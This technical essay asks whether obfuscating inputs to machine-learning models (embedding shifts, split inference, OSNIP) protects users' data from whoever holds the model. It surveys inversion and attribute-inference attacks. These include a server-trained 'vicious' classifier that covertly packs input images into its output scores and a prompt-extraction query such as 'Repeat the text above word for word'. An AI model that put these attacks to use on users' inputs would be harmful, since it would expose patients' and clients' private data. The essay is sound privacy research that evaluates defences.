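# Does obfuscating a model's inputs protect them from someone who holds the model?

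## The setting, the adversary and what counts as privacy

Input obfuscation is a set of techniques for using a machine-learning model on someone else's computer without sending a readable input. Software on the user's side scrambles, shifts or blurs the input before sending it. The remote model works directly on the altered version and returns a correct or nearly correct answer. The server never decrypts anything, unlike sealed hardware, and it does ordinary arithmetic at close to ordinary speed, unlike systems that compute on encrypted data.

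The question is whether the altered input hides anything from a model holder, meaning a person or company that has the same model. The model holder is usually the operator, the company running the server. For an open-weight model, whose developer has put its parameters online for download, anyone can be a model holder.

A clinic may want a large model to read a chest scan or summarise a consultation note. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes its choice between running a smaller, weaker model on its own machines and sending the patient's data to an outside server. The clinic can encrypt the note on its disks and on the network, but this doesn't protect the note while it is "in use" by the model. *BeamClean* (2025) explains that a language model needs either plaintext tokens or vectors that match those tokens one for one.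 Obfuscation is meant to protect the data during this processing.

The input $x$ is the clinic's scan or note. The clinic's software applies a transform $T$ to it, and the server receives only the protected input $z = T(x)$. The model is $f$, and the scheme is useful if $f(z)$ is close to $f(x)$.

A model's results on obfuscated inputs can be close to its original results in overall accuracy or question by question. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained a transform for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and scored it on 1,490 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell only from 82.3% to 80.7%, but 68 right answers became wrong and 45 wrong answers became right. A clinic would want to know about the 68 new errors, which the change in overall accuracy doesn't show.

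### Where the transform acts

$T$ can work on the raw input. In NetApp's *Inferencing accuracy comparison*, engineers ran an image-detection model on raw pictures, then on the same pictures obfuscated by a Protopia AI product, whose ALPHA setting controls the amount of obfuscation. The equivalent for text is to replace a name or phone number with a placeholder. Roopa and Roopa note that this changes the question the model has to answer, and so it can change the answer.

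Most recent work on text applies the transform one step later, after the text has been turned into vectors. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in its embedding table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers. In Qwen3.8-27B the table has 248,320 rows, one per vocabulary entry, and each row holds 5,120 numbers. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors, so the clinic can do the lookup itself and send the server vectors instead of text.

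Moving the lookup hides nothing by itself, because the table of an open-weight model is public. Anyone can run it backwards. Write $e_j$ for row $j$ of the table and $z_i$ for the vector the clinic sent in position $i$. The nearest-neighbour lookup measures the distance from $z_i$ to every row and picks the closest:

$$\hat{x}_i = \arg\min_j \lVert z_i - e_j \rVert$$

If the clinic sends an unaltered row, the distance to the right token is zero and the lookup always returns it. If $T$ changes the vector slightly, the right row is usually still the closest. Shuffling the order of the vectors does not help much either, because an adversary can often re-identify them by matching them against a public table, according to *DeepInvert* (2026). To defeat the lookup, $T$ must move a vector closer to another token's row than to the right one. The share of tokens for which this happens is the hiding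 rate, and many designers report it as their measure of privacy.

The third place is deeper in the network. A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3.8-27B). Each layer mixes in information from other positions, so the vector for "mass" in "a mass in the left lung" grows different from the vector for "mass" in a physics text. A vector at any point in this stack is called a hidden state. The model converts the final hidden state into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

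In split inference, the user's device runs the first layers of the model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a trusted local processor handles the embedding step and the final step that produces logits, while an untrusted cloud processor runs the layers in between. Raw tokens never leave the device. This gives less protection if the cloud operator holds the full model, because it then has its own copies of the layers kept on the device and can run them on whatever it receives.

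The same arrangement is possible near the output of an image classifier. *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* (2024), from Meta, adds random noise to the "features", the activations in the last layers before the final classifier. Here $T$ is everything the user's side computes, including both the early layers and the noise.

### What the adversary has

An attack can only be as good as what the attacker starts with. For this reason MIT Media Lab's *Benchmarking Privacy in Machine Learning Prediction* includes several reconstruction methods, each built for an adversary with different background knowledge. The possessions that matter here are these:

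- Protected inputs. The operator receives every $z$ as a matter of course. Researchers usually suppose an operator who is "honest but curious", who runs the model as promised and also tries to read what arrives. A large archive helps, because a transform that never changes will treat the clinic's ten-thousandth note the same way as its first.
- The weights, including the embedding table. With these the adversary can run all or part of $f$ on any input it likes and compare the result with what the clinic sent.
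- A copy of $T$. The transform has to reach the clinic's computers in order to do its job, and software that reaches customers reaches other people too.
- The key, if there is one. A key is a secret value that $T$ depends on, such as a random seed that each clinic draws for itself. The standing assumption is that the adversary does not have it.
- Matched pairs, meaning some inputs together with their protected versions. A clinic's letterhead or a stock closing phrase could supply them. Roopa and Roopa suggest another supply, which they have not tested: the tokens that a transform fails to hide decode correctly, so each gives the adversary an original vector alongside its altered one.
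- The power to choose inputs. An adversary who can open an account, or who has a copy of $T$ and its key, can put its own sentences through and study what comes out.

A passive adversary only watches the protected inputs that users send. A chosen-input adversary can also put its own inputs through the transform, which can let it recover much more. On 96 short prompts, Roopa and Roopa measured a hiding rate of 59.7%, meaning that the plain lookup failed more often than it worked. They then attacked the same protected vectors as a chosen-input adversary and recovered all 2,794 content tokens. In their survey of earlier transforms, nearly all the designers had tested their systems only against passive decoders.

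Security engineers hold that a designer should not assume the adversary lacks $T$. They follow a rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe even after it falls into enemy hands, so that only the key needs to be secret. One reason for the rule is that a clinic whose key leaks can draw another in a moment without affecting anyone else, whereas a leaked design exposes every customer at once and takes months to replace. Another is that an adversary who must guess a random 128-bit key faces $2^{128}$ possibilities, but nobody can quantify how hard it is to guess or imitate the workings of a neural network. Finally, outsiders can look for faults in a design only if they know it.

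Roopa and Roopa follow the rule by treating the transform's weights as known to the adversary, even though a clinic could keep them on its own premises. In 42 combinations, they used one trained copy of the transform to attack inputs protected by a separately trained copy, and they recovered every content token each time. Keeping the weights secret would therefore not have protected the clinic against that adversary.

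### Four standards of privacy

Suppose the clinic's note reads "58-year-old woman, BMI 41, type 2 diabetes, starting insulin", where BMI is body-mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. What should the operator be unable to learn from $z$?

The weakest standard is no exact recovery, which means the operator cannot reproduce the note word for word. A high hiding rate does not establish this, because it shows only that a single decoder failed. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two words, with "benign" at (1, 0) and "malignant" at (0, 1), and a transform rotates the plane by half a turn. "Benign" moves to (−1, 0), where its nearest row is "malignant", and "malignant" moves to (0, −1), where its nearest row is "benign". The hiding rate is 100%, but another half turn restores the original vectors. Roopa and Roopa make the general point that rotations defeat the lookup completely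 but preserve every distance between vectors, so the pattern of repeated and related words remains visible.

Some designers instead justify this standard by the loss of information. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues that when several distinct inputs share one protected vector, nobody can uniquely identify the original. This is correct, but it guarantees little privacy. If every pixel of a portrait is rounded to the nearest even number, many portraits will share each result, but the face will still be recognizable. The paper also tests a more demanding standard by training a decoder on protected inputs and evaluating it on unseen records.

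That standard is no approximate recovery. "Diabetic woman in her fifties, obese, put on insulin" is not the clinic's note, but a patient would hardly care about the difference. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026) turns the idea into a test. If $\hat{x}$ is the adversary's reconstruction, the attack succeeds when

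$$\mathrm{Sim}(x, \hat{x}) \ge \eta$$

where Sim is a similarity score and $\eta$ a threshold between 0 and 1. Both are the evaluator's to choose, and the choice matters. One common score, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest run of words, gaps allowed, that two texts have in common. It gives "evidence of malignancy" about 0.86 out of 1 as a reconstruction of "no evidence of malignancy", and it gives a faithful paraphrase in different words close to nothing. A low score therefore cannot show that the content stayed private.

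An adversary may want only one fact about the input, such as the patient's sex. Learning that fact without recovering the rest of the input is called attribute inference, and a scheme that passes every reconstruction test can still allow it. In a medical example from *Robust Privacy* (2026), a model recommends insulin mainly on the basis of BMI, so anyone who sees the recommendation can narrow the patient's BMI to a tight range. The adversary in that example sees only the model's answers, which a model holder can produce by running $f$ on $z$.

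The strongest standard is indistinguishability, which cryptographers define through a game:

1. The adversary picks any two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$.
2. A referee flips a fair coin to get $b$, which is 0 or 1, and hands the adversary $z = T(x_b)$.
3. The adversary guesses $b$.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is $|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The transform passes if no adversary with realistic computing power can get an advantage noticeably above zero. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem, the encoding of images before training, and uses a game of this kind to define "strong privacy".

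Passing the game takes care of the weaker standards. If an adversary could read a patient's sex from $z$, it would submit one note about a man and one about a woman and win. The reverse does not hold, and a simple case shows how far apart the standards are. Let $T$ have no key and no randomness. However violently it scrambles the note, the adversary can compute $T(x_0)$ on its own machine, check whether the result equals $z$, and win every time. So by Kerckhoffs's rule a transform needs a key or fresh randomness even to be a candidate. (Local differential privacy, a guarantee that designers can get from added noise, relaxes the game: a parameter $\epsilon$ caps how differently $T$ may treat any two inputs, instead of requiring the difference to be negligible.)

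### The disagreement

Designers of these systems mostly claim a useful protection weaker than indistinguishability. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, send the server obfuscated embeddings instead of text and present this as a way to stop the operator inferring the prompt. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which applies a secret rotation to the embeddings, is more careful. It disclaims formal cryptographic guarantees and aims only to block the direct nearest-neighbour attack, so that an adversary must first solve the much harder problem of working out the rotation.

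Commercial claims are bolder. In a press release about infrastructure for government ministries, Wand AI and Protopia AI promise protected inputs with "no decoder on the host and accuracy parity to plaintext", and say that the scheme does not depend on sealed hardware. Having no decoder on the host means only that the operator hasn't installed one, which doesn't rule out a model holder building one.

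Fitzsimons (2026) gave the bluntest opposing view in *The Emperor's New Embeddings*, presented that June at PEPR, a privacy engineering conference run by the computing association USENIX. He criticized tools that transform an input so that it is hard to recover but a model can still use it. In his abstract, he asks whether this sounds too good to be true and answers, "That's because it is!" He promised to cover how poorly these tools measure privacy, the fundamental limits on their protection, and the alternatives. Fitzsimons is chief technology officer of Oblivious, an Irish privacy-technology company, and did the work with Daniel Simmons-Marengo, Tudor Cebere and Damien Desfontaines.

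The abstract contains no attack and no measurement, and PEPR is a venue for talks with no formal proceedings, according to USENIX's *PEPR '26 Call for Participation*. The thesis therefore depends on attacks and proofs that others have published. It is also broader than some of the earlier criticism. In *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues broke one scheme and concluded that obfuscating embeddings fails to protect users "without a solid and deliberate security design and analysis", so a scheme with such a design and analysis could still protect them.

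Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides assuming different adversaries and standards of privacy. A transform may stop an eavesdropper who has neither the model nor a copy of $T$, and still do nothing against the operator. Desfontaines argues on his blog, Ted is writing things, that designers of systems sold as "privacy-preserving" should provide a robust security analysis and well-defined assumptions about the attacker, without which nobody would take a new cryptographic protocol seriously. A hiding rate reported without stating what the adversary knows falls far short of this.

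## What the adversary learns by running the model on the protected input

An operator who holds the model can learn something from a protected input by running the model on it, without decoding the input. A useful transform keeps $f(z)$ close to $f(x)$, so an operator who computes $f(z)$ gets the answer the clinic wanted. If the model labels the clinic's scan "malignant", the operator knows that one of the clinic's patients has a malignant-looking scan, however thoroughly the transform scrambled the pixels.

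In most systems the operator has to compute the model's answer to provide the service, so Roopa and Roopa don't try to protect it. The operator can read the answer, including any diagnosis repeated in a summary of a consultation note. It can also see how long the prompt was, how many tokens the model generated and how long that took.

### The label

If the model gives $z$ the same label as $x$ in a fraction $1-\delta$ of cases, an adversary who runs the model on $z$ learns the model's label for $x$ with that reliability. The transform by Roopa and Roopa left 94.5% of the model's correct answers unchanged, and the 68 it changed were mostly ones the model had been unsure of. It changed 29 of the 73 correct answers where the top option had led the runner-up by less than half a logit, but only 3 of the 597 where the lead was four logits or more. The adversary's inference is therefore most reliable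 for the inputs on which the model is most confident.

The label is also enough to win the indistinguishability game. The adversary submits a benign scan as $x_0$ and a malignant one as $x_1$, runs $f$ on the $z$ it gets back, and names the scan with the matching label. It wins whenever the transform preserves the label, so its advantage is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}-\delta$. A key doesn't prevent this, because the adversary runs only $f$ and never needs $T$. Fresh randomness doesn't prevent it either if the label is preserved. Carlini and colleagues extend the argument to encodings that must support many classification tasks. Unless the user can hide the output too, the best a designer can promise is that the operator learns only the answer.

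Even that promise protects less than it seems to, because the model's output is evidence about the input. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. *Robust Privacy* reports that they inferred the patient's genetic markers by combining the predicted dose with background facts about the patient.

*Robust Privacy* measures the same kind of leak from a yes-or-no label. The experiment uses 100,000 medical insurance records and a classifier that marks people as high risk. The attacker knows that a person was labeled high risk and knows everything in their record except their age. It runs the classifier on copies of the record with different ages, searching from 0 to 60 for the youngest age that still gets the label. This narrows the person's age to a median interval of 23.5 years. A model holder could do the same to the clinic's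 patients without inverting $T$, by comparing $f(z)$ with the model's output on made-up plain records. Knowing every other field is a strong assumption, though it is standard in research on attribute inference.

### From the label to the scores

A model holder also sees the logits behind the label. A label from a ten-class classifier carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, whereas the logits are ten real numbers. Designers often preserve these numbers on purpose. Roopa and Roopa trained their transform by penalising any difference between the model's next-token probabilities on the plain prompt and on the protected one. The better this training works, the more closely $f(z)$ matches all of $f(x)$, so an adversary can infer from $f(z)$ whatever it could infer from $f(x)$.

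Working backwards from a model's outputs to its inputs is called model inversion. The best-known early case is from 2015, when Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces from the confidence values of a face classifier that they could only query. The term covers two attacks that have quite different consequences here. One of them recovers a typical member of a class $c$, by searching for the input that the model scores highest for that class:

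$$\hat{x}_c = \arg\max_{x'} f_c(x')$$

This formula doesn't use the user's input, so obfuscating that input doesn't change the result. If each class is one person, as in a face recogniser, the result may resemble that person, and the people harmed are those in the training data. If the class is "malignant", the result is a generic malignant-looking scan that belongs to no patient.

The other attack tries to recover the particular input behind a particular output:

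$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert f(x') - f(z) \rVert$$

The clinic's main concern is that an adversary could recover the original scan from its scores. This is difficult because a classifier discards most of its input, so many different scans have nearly the same scores. An adversary who searches for a scan with matching scores may well find a plausible one that has the right diagnosis but isn't the patient's.

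An operator who trains the model can remove this obstacle. Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2022), in *Vicious Classifiers*, considered a user who runs an image classifier entirely on their own device and sends the server nothing but the output scores. The server trains the classifier $\mathcal{F}$ together with a second network $\mathcal{G}$, which takes the scores and tries to redraw the image. It adjusts the classifier to reduce

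$$L = \beta^C L^C + \beta^R L^R$$

where $L^C$ is the classification error, $L^R$ is the error in the redrawn image, and the two weights $\beta$ set their relative importance. The classifier learns to pack a description of the image into the exact values of its scores, while the highest score still falls on the right class. The server keeps $\mathcal{G}$ secret. The table gives results with the redrawing error weighted three times as heavily as the classification error. SSIM is a measure of similarity between two images, with 1 for identical ones.

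| Images | Output scores | Accuracy, honest training | Accuracy, joint training | SSIM of redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 10 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR100 (the same, more classes) | 100 | 68.1% | 64.6% | 0.65 |
| TinyImageNet (the same, more varied) | 200 | 47.0% | 42.7% | 0.69 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 40 | 88.4% | 86.4% | 0.84 |

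On the face images, the model loses two points of accuracy, and the server can reconstruct the faces fairly well. Reconstructions generally improve as the model outputs more scores, but the gains shrink. On the faces, going from one attribute to five raised SSIM by about 0.14, and going from five to ten raised it by only 0.05. Malekzadeh and Gündüz also tried having the user convert the scores to probabilities before sending them. This made the attack harder but didn't stop it. On TinyImageNet, the server had to give up about three more points of accuracy to get pictures of similar quality.

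The attack was tested only on small images and one type of network, with no transform in front of the classifier. Still, a transform that closely preserved the scores would also preserve the description of the input hidden in them. The attack requires the adversary to have trained the model, as either its operator or its developer, so the results have little bearing on an honestly trained model that the clinic chose itself. Users can't tell which kind of model they have just by having full access to the weights. Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose checking how close a model is to the best solution for its stated task, but this takes several rounds of training and somebody has to choose a threshold.

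An adversary who sees no scores at all can get a substitute by probing. Moran and Juvekar (2019), in *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures*, looked at a model that runs on an encrypted image. Some encryption schemes let the server add a number of its choice to an encrypted value without reading it, so the server can perturb an image that it can't see. Moran and Juvekar assumed that the server could detect only whether the perturbed image fell into the same class as the original, and never which class that was. Their attack has three steps:

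1. Fix 100 random perturbations $N_1, \dots, N_{100}$, each the size of the image.
2. For each one, find the smallest $\epsilon_i > 0$ at which the class of $x + \epsilon_i N_i$ differs from the class of $x$. The 100 values of $\epsilon_i$ form a fingerprint of the image.
3. Train a decoder to turn fingerprints into images, using images that the adversary already has.

On handwritten digits, the decoder recovered the right digit along with its slant, stroke width and curvature. Moran and Juvekar call the results preliminary. They show pictures and no score, they assume that the adversary has the model's own training images, and they expect that full recovery may be impossible on harder data. (What encryption leaves exposed through the answers is a question of its own.)

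A model holder with an obfuscated input has an advantage over Moran and Juvekar's server, because it has $z$ as ordinary numbers, can add anything to it, and sees every logit. But adding $N_i$ to $z$ is equivalent to adding it to $x$ only if $T(x + N_i) = T(x) + N_i$, as with a fixed shift. For other transforms, the adversary would have to train its decoder on protected inputs it makes itself, which requires a chosen-input adversary.

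### A second classifier on the same inputs

The operator can also train a new classifier that takes protected inputs and predicts something the clinic's model doesn't, such as the patient's sex. For this it needs some labelled examples and a way to apply the transform to them.

Neural networks tend to learn more than their task requires, which makes it easier for an adversary to infer attributes of the input. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this tendency overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They found that a network trained only to tell men from women in photographs also learned to recognise individual identity and race, including races absent from its training data. An adversary who sees the hidden states can infer these attributes from them. Song and Shmatikov conclude that, for some tasks, censoring the unwanted attributes cannot prevent overlearning.

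*Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks* (Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when the designer fails to foresee an attribute that the adversary wants to infer. In its version of split inference, the user's device obfuscates the features of an image before sending them to the server. The adversary knows both halves of the model, the training data and the obfuscation method, and trains a separate classifier for each attribute.

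The task was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling. As a baseline, Samragh and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the device's half of the network learns to defeat a mock attacker while keeping the main task accurate. Their mock attacker predicted gender. The resulting features hid gender, but newly trained classifiers could still detect heavy makeup and lipstick. Training against a list of sensitive attributes protects those attributes but may protect little else.

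Their own method needs no list. The server's first layer multiplies the feature vector by a matrix $W$, which sends some directions in the vector to zero. The device can delete those directions without changing the answer. It can then also delete the directions that $W$ shrinks the most, which changes the answer slightly. Deleting only the directions that $W$ sends to zero lowered the adversary's accuracy, and so did running more layers on the device. In the smile test, they kept only one component. This sharply reduced what the adversary could learn about gender, makeup and lipstick, but did much less to hide high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, because smiling people tend to have both.

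With one component left, nearly everything in the protected input served the task, but the adversary could still infer traits that go along with a smile, such as high cheekbones. No transform can prevent such inferences while keeping the answer correct. For example, a clinic whose model recommends insulin can't hide from the operator that the patient is probably diabetic.

### Putting questions to a language model

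A language model answers questions about whatever text it receives, so the operator may not need to train a second classifier. Once the operator has the protected vectors for the clinic's note, it can look up the unprotected vectors for its own question, such as "How old is the patient?" or "Repeat the text above word for word", place them after the note and run the model. If the model can use the protected note to answer the clinic's question, it may also be able to use the note to answer the operator's.

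Roopa and Roopa do not test this argument on their transform, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on obfuscated embeddings. It is plausible for two reasons. The client sends the formatting tokens around the prompt unaltered, so the model already handles a mixture of plain and protected vectors. The model also generates its reply one token at a time and takes each token back in as a plain vector, so it already handles plain text that follows protected text. In a small pilot with free-text prompts, 3 of 70 answers that had been correct became wrong under the transform. The pilot is too small to conclude much from, but it gives no sign that open-ended questions fail.

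The closest published trial goes against the argument. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) covers a company hiding its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model, from the public. The method rewrites the instructions into an unreadable form that produces the same behaviour. An attacker then asks the model to reveal them. Plain instructions frequently leaked in full, but none of 105 attack queries recovered any part of the obfuscated ones, so a model can apparently act on an input that it can't restate. However, those attackers could only talk to the model, and someone who holds it can also read its hidden states and logits. A system prompt is also easier to hide than a patient's note, since it only has to produce the right general behaviour, while the note has to support correct answers about its details.

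Other experiments ask a language model to restore text in which a privacy tool has replaced words. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, showed models a few pairs of original and altered text and had them reconstruct the rest. Recovery rates ran from 72% for LLaMA-2 (70B) to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the attack links the altered text to passages from the models' own training data, so part of the success may be due to memorization, and a patient's note would not be in that data. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) reports that language models can infer the original meaning and sometimes weaken the protection, but that running one over the altered text before release can also strengthen it.

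Two further papers use the operator's model as the attacker in their evaluations. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) measures leakage by instructing the remote model to recover the replaced words, and *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) adds instructions to the rewritten text intended to make the cloud model reconstruct the user's original. In all of these papers, the server receives words, and the model has to infer the original text. A vector scheme instead gives the model an input that it is supposed to process as if it were the original.

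Asking the model for the whole note is also the hardest version of the test for the operator. A curious operator could get most of what they want from twenty short questions about age, sex, medication and diagnosis. A scheme that made the model answer such questions badly for the operator would probably make it answer them badly for the clinic too. Anyone with a working transform and the model could check this in an afternoon. They would also need to ask the model the same questions without the note, to see how much it can guess.

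### Attempts to hide the answer

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Language Model Inference with Instance Obfuscation*, try to hide the label itself in text classification. The user joins the real text $x$ to an unrelated text $b$, the obfuscator, which the model classifies with high confidence. The user then sends the joined text $[b;x]$ and, separately, $b$ alone. The obfuscator shifts the model's answer for the joined text towards the obfuscator's label, and the user works out the true answer from the difference between the two results.

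In their example, a patient asks a diagnosis service about an illness. The obfuscator alone gets 0.12 for "yes" and 0.88 for "no". The joined text gets 0.35 and 0.65. A server that looks at the joined text reads "no", but adding $x$ raised "yes" by 0.23, so the true answer is "yes". One obfuscator gives unstable results, so the user repeats this with one for each possible label, or several. With $|C|$ labels and $n$ obfuscators per label, the user picks the label $i$ with the largest average rise:

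$$\arg\max_{i} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} \left( c_i^{[b_j;x]} - c_i^{b_j} \right)$$

where $c_i$ is the model's score for label $i$. Each input then takes up to $2n|C|$ requests instead of one. For a five-label task with $n=1$ that is ten, or a little over five if the user reuses the obfuscators across many inputs.

Obfuscation gives partial protection. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the model is right 92.4% of the time without obfuscation. With it, the user recovers the right label 91.3% of the time, and an attacker who accepts the model's output as the label is right 77.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a five-label version, the user is right 46.7% of the time and the attacker 33.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. Repeating the obfuscator ten times within each request lowers the attacker's accuracy on SST-2 to about 55%, but it also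 lowers the user's to about 82%.

Those figures also assume that the server can't tell which requests belong together. A server that can match $[b;x]$ to $b$ can do the same subtraction as the user and get the answer. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues rely on a separate input-protection method, which must be irreversible and give a different result each time for the same text. They switched it off in the main experiments. With it on, they calculate that an attacker facing 100 requests on a three-label task would have to try more than a billion combinations to find the six that belong together. That figure assumes the attacker picks at random, but the obfuscators for SST-2 are texts that the model classifies with over 99% confidence, and a server could perhaps use that to separate them from the joined texts. The method also brings back the original problem, since a model holder who can undo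 the input protection gets both the text and the label. Yao and colleagues say that the method doesn't suit models that generate text.

*Robust Privacy* accepts that the answer is visible and limits what the answer reveals about the input. An input $x$ has $(R, \alpha)$-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every input within distance $R$ of $x$ gets the same label. The proof of what this buys is short. Suppose an adversary picks some $x'$ within $R$ of $x$, sees the label of one of the two, and has to say which it was. If the two labels are the same, the adversary can only guess and is right half the time. If the guarantee has failed, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, it may always be right. So it wins with probability at most

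$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$$

This is the indistinguishability game, except that the adversary must choose two inputs that differ by at most $R$. Two patients who differ by more than $R$ may still be easy to tell apart.

The service obtains the guarantee by adding random noise to many copies of the input, classifying each one and returning the majority label. In the insurance experiment, with 5,000 copies per query, this widened the attacker's median age interval from 23.5 years to 27.7, while accuracy fell from 100% to 92.9%. With more noise, the interval grew to 30.0 years and accuracy fell to 84.2%. Classifying more copies improved both privacy and accuracy but takes more computing time.

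The guarantee holds against someone who sees only the final label, such as a stranger reading the patient's phone, but not against the operator, who has the underlying classifier and can run it without the noise on whatever the clinic sends. It also doesn't stop distillation, in which an outsider collects the answers to many queries and trains a copy of the model on them. The copy gives the outsider much of what a model holder has.

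## Learned shifts of text embeddings and how they are removed

A designer who accepts that the operator will see the answer can still try to hide the wording of the clinic's note. One way is to add a shift to each token's vector before sending it. The shift has to move the vector close to the wrong row of the embedding table, so that a nearest-neighbour lookup returns the wrong token, while leaving the model's answer nearly unchanged. This is possible because some changes to a model's input affect its output strongly and others hardly affect it.

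### Why a vector can move far while the answer stays put

Suppose a model computes a single score, $w \cdot x$, with $w = (1, 0)$. The input $(2, 3)$ scores $1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 3 = 2$, and so does $(2, -40)$. A user whose real input is $(2, 3)$ can therefore send $(2, -40)$ and still get the right score. The server's operator can't tell that the second coordinate was 3, but can read the first, which the user had to leave unchanged because the score depends on it.

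The shifts that never change the score form the model's null space. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $A$, the null space is

$$N(A) = \{ v : Av = 0 \}$$

and adding any $v$ from it gives $A(x+v) = Ax$, however long $v$ is. If the input has $n$ numbers, the null space has $n - \text{rank}(A)$ dimensions, where the rank counts the independent directions that $A$ responds to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, tried such shifts on small photographs and compared the outputs of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, before and after. Even the largest shift changed the outputs by only about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. Random noise at the same setting changed them by about 5.

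Chen and colleagues suggest using these shifts to hide pictures from a server. In their test, the shifts did not reduce accuracy, while mild random noise reduced it by 32 points. It is less clear how well the shifts hid the pictures, because two similarity measures gave opposite results on whether the shifted or the noisy pictures were more like the originals.

They also argue that an attacker who has the network's weights can't determine the original, because infinitely many originals are consistent with one shifted picture. That is correct, but the attacker can still get a lot. A model holder knows $A$, so it can compute the null space and delete the part of the picture that lies in it. If $P$ is the matrix that keeps only that part, then

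$$(I-P)(x+v) = (I-P)x$$

The remainder exactly matches the part of the original input that affects the layer's output. In the two-coordinate example, the attacker deletes the second coordinate and is left with $(2, 0)$. If a layer turned 3,072 input numbers into 2,000 outputs, the shift could hide 1,072 dimensions and the attacker would recover the other 2,000. The attacker could probably guess some of the hidden part too, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

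Language models don't have a null space this clean. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind them, adds its result to the vector it received, so a direction that doesn't affect one layer's result still reaches the next layer. Designers of text transforms instead look for shifts that change the answer only slightly, and these shifts depend on the input.

### OSNIP and its key

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, extend the idea to language models. Write $h$ for the original vector and $f$ for the part of the model after the embedding lookup, which outputs next-token probabilities. Their "semantic null space" is the set of vectors that produce nearly the same probabilities as $h$:

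$$\mathcal{S}_\delta(h) = \{ z : d(f(h), f(z)) \le \delta \}$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and $\delta$ is the tolerance. This set includes $h$ itself, so it provides no privacy. Cao and colleagues therefore also require $z$ to point in a very different direction from $h$:

$$\mathcal{O}_\varepsilon(h) = \{ z : |\cos(h, z)| \le \varepsilon \}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors that satisfy both conditions make up the "obfuscated semantic null space", which gives OSNIP part of its name.

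They prove a condition under which this space isn't empty. Suppose $z$ must have the same length as $h$, so that it lies on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and let $\alpha_\delta(h)$ be the fraction of the sphere where the answer stays within $\delta$. A suitable $z$ exists if

$$\alpha_\delta(h) > 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-2)\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the fraction that aren't. If the answer-preserving region covers a larger fraction of the sphere than this bound, some of it must be nearly perpendicular to $h$. With $d = 5{,}120$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$.

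The theorem gives no value for $\alpha_\delta(h)$, the chance that a vector of the right length pointing in a random direction works as well as the real one. That chance could be far below $10^{-11}$, so this condition may be harder to meet than it looks. Cao and colleagues compared their trained shift with random noise of the same size on one prompt. With the trained shift, the model's hidden states began far from the originals and converged on them in the deeper layers. With random noise, they didn't recover consistently. The fact that training finds suitable vectors is better evidence that they exist.

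The theorem also doesn't determine whether an attacker can recover $h$ from $z$. For example, a quarter turn takes $(2, 3)$ to the perpendicular vector $(-3, 2)$, and anyone can reverse the turn.

To find suitable vectors, a trusted third party trains a small network, the encryptor $R$, using gradients from the server's model. The encryptor takes $h$ and a user's secret key $k$ and outputs $z = R(h, k)$. Training minimises

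$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(z)\big) + \lambda_1 \max\big(0, |\cos(h,z)| - \varepsilon\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(0, m - \lVert R(h,k_1) - R(h,k_2) \rVert\big)$$

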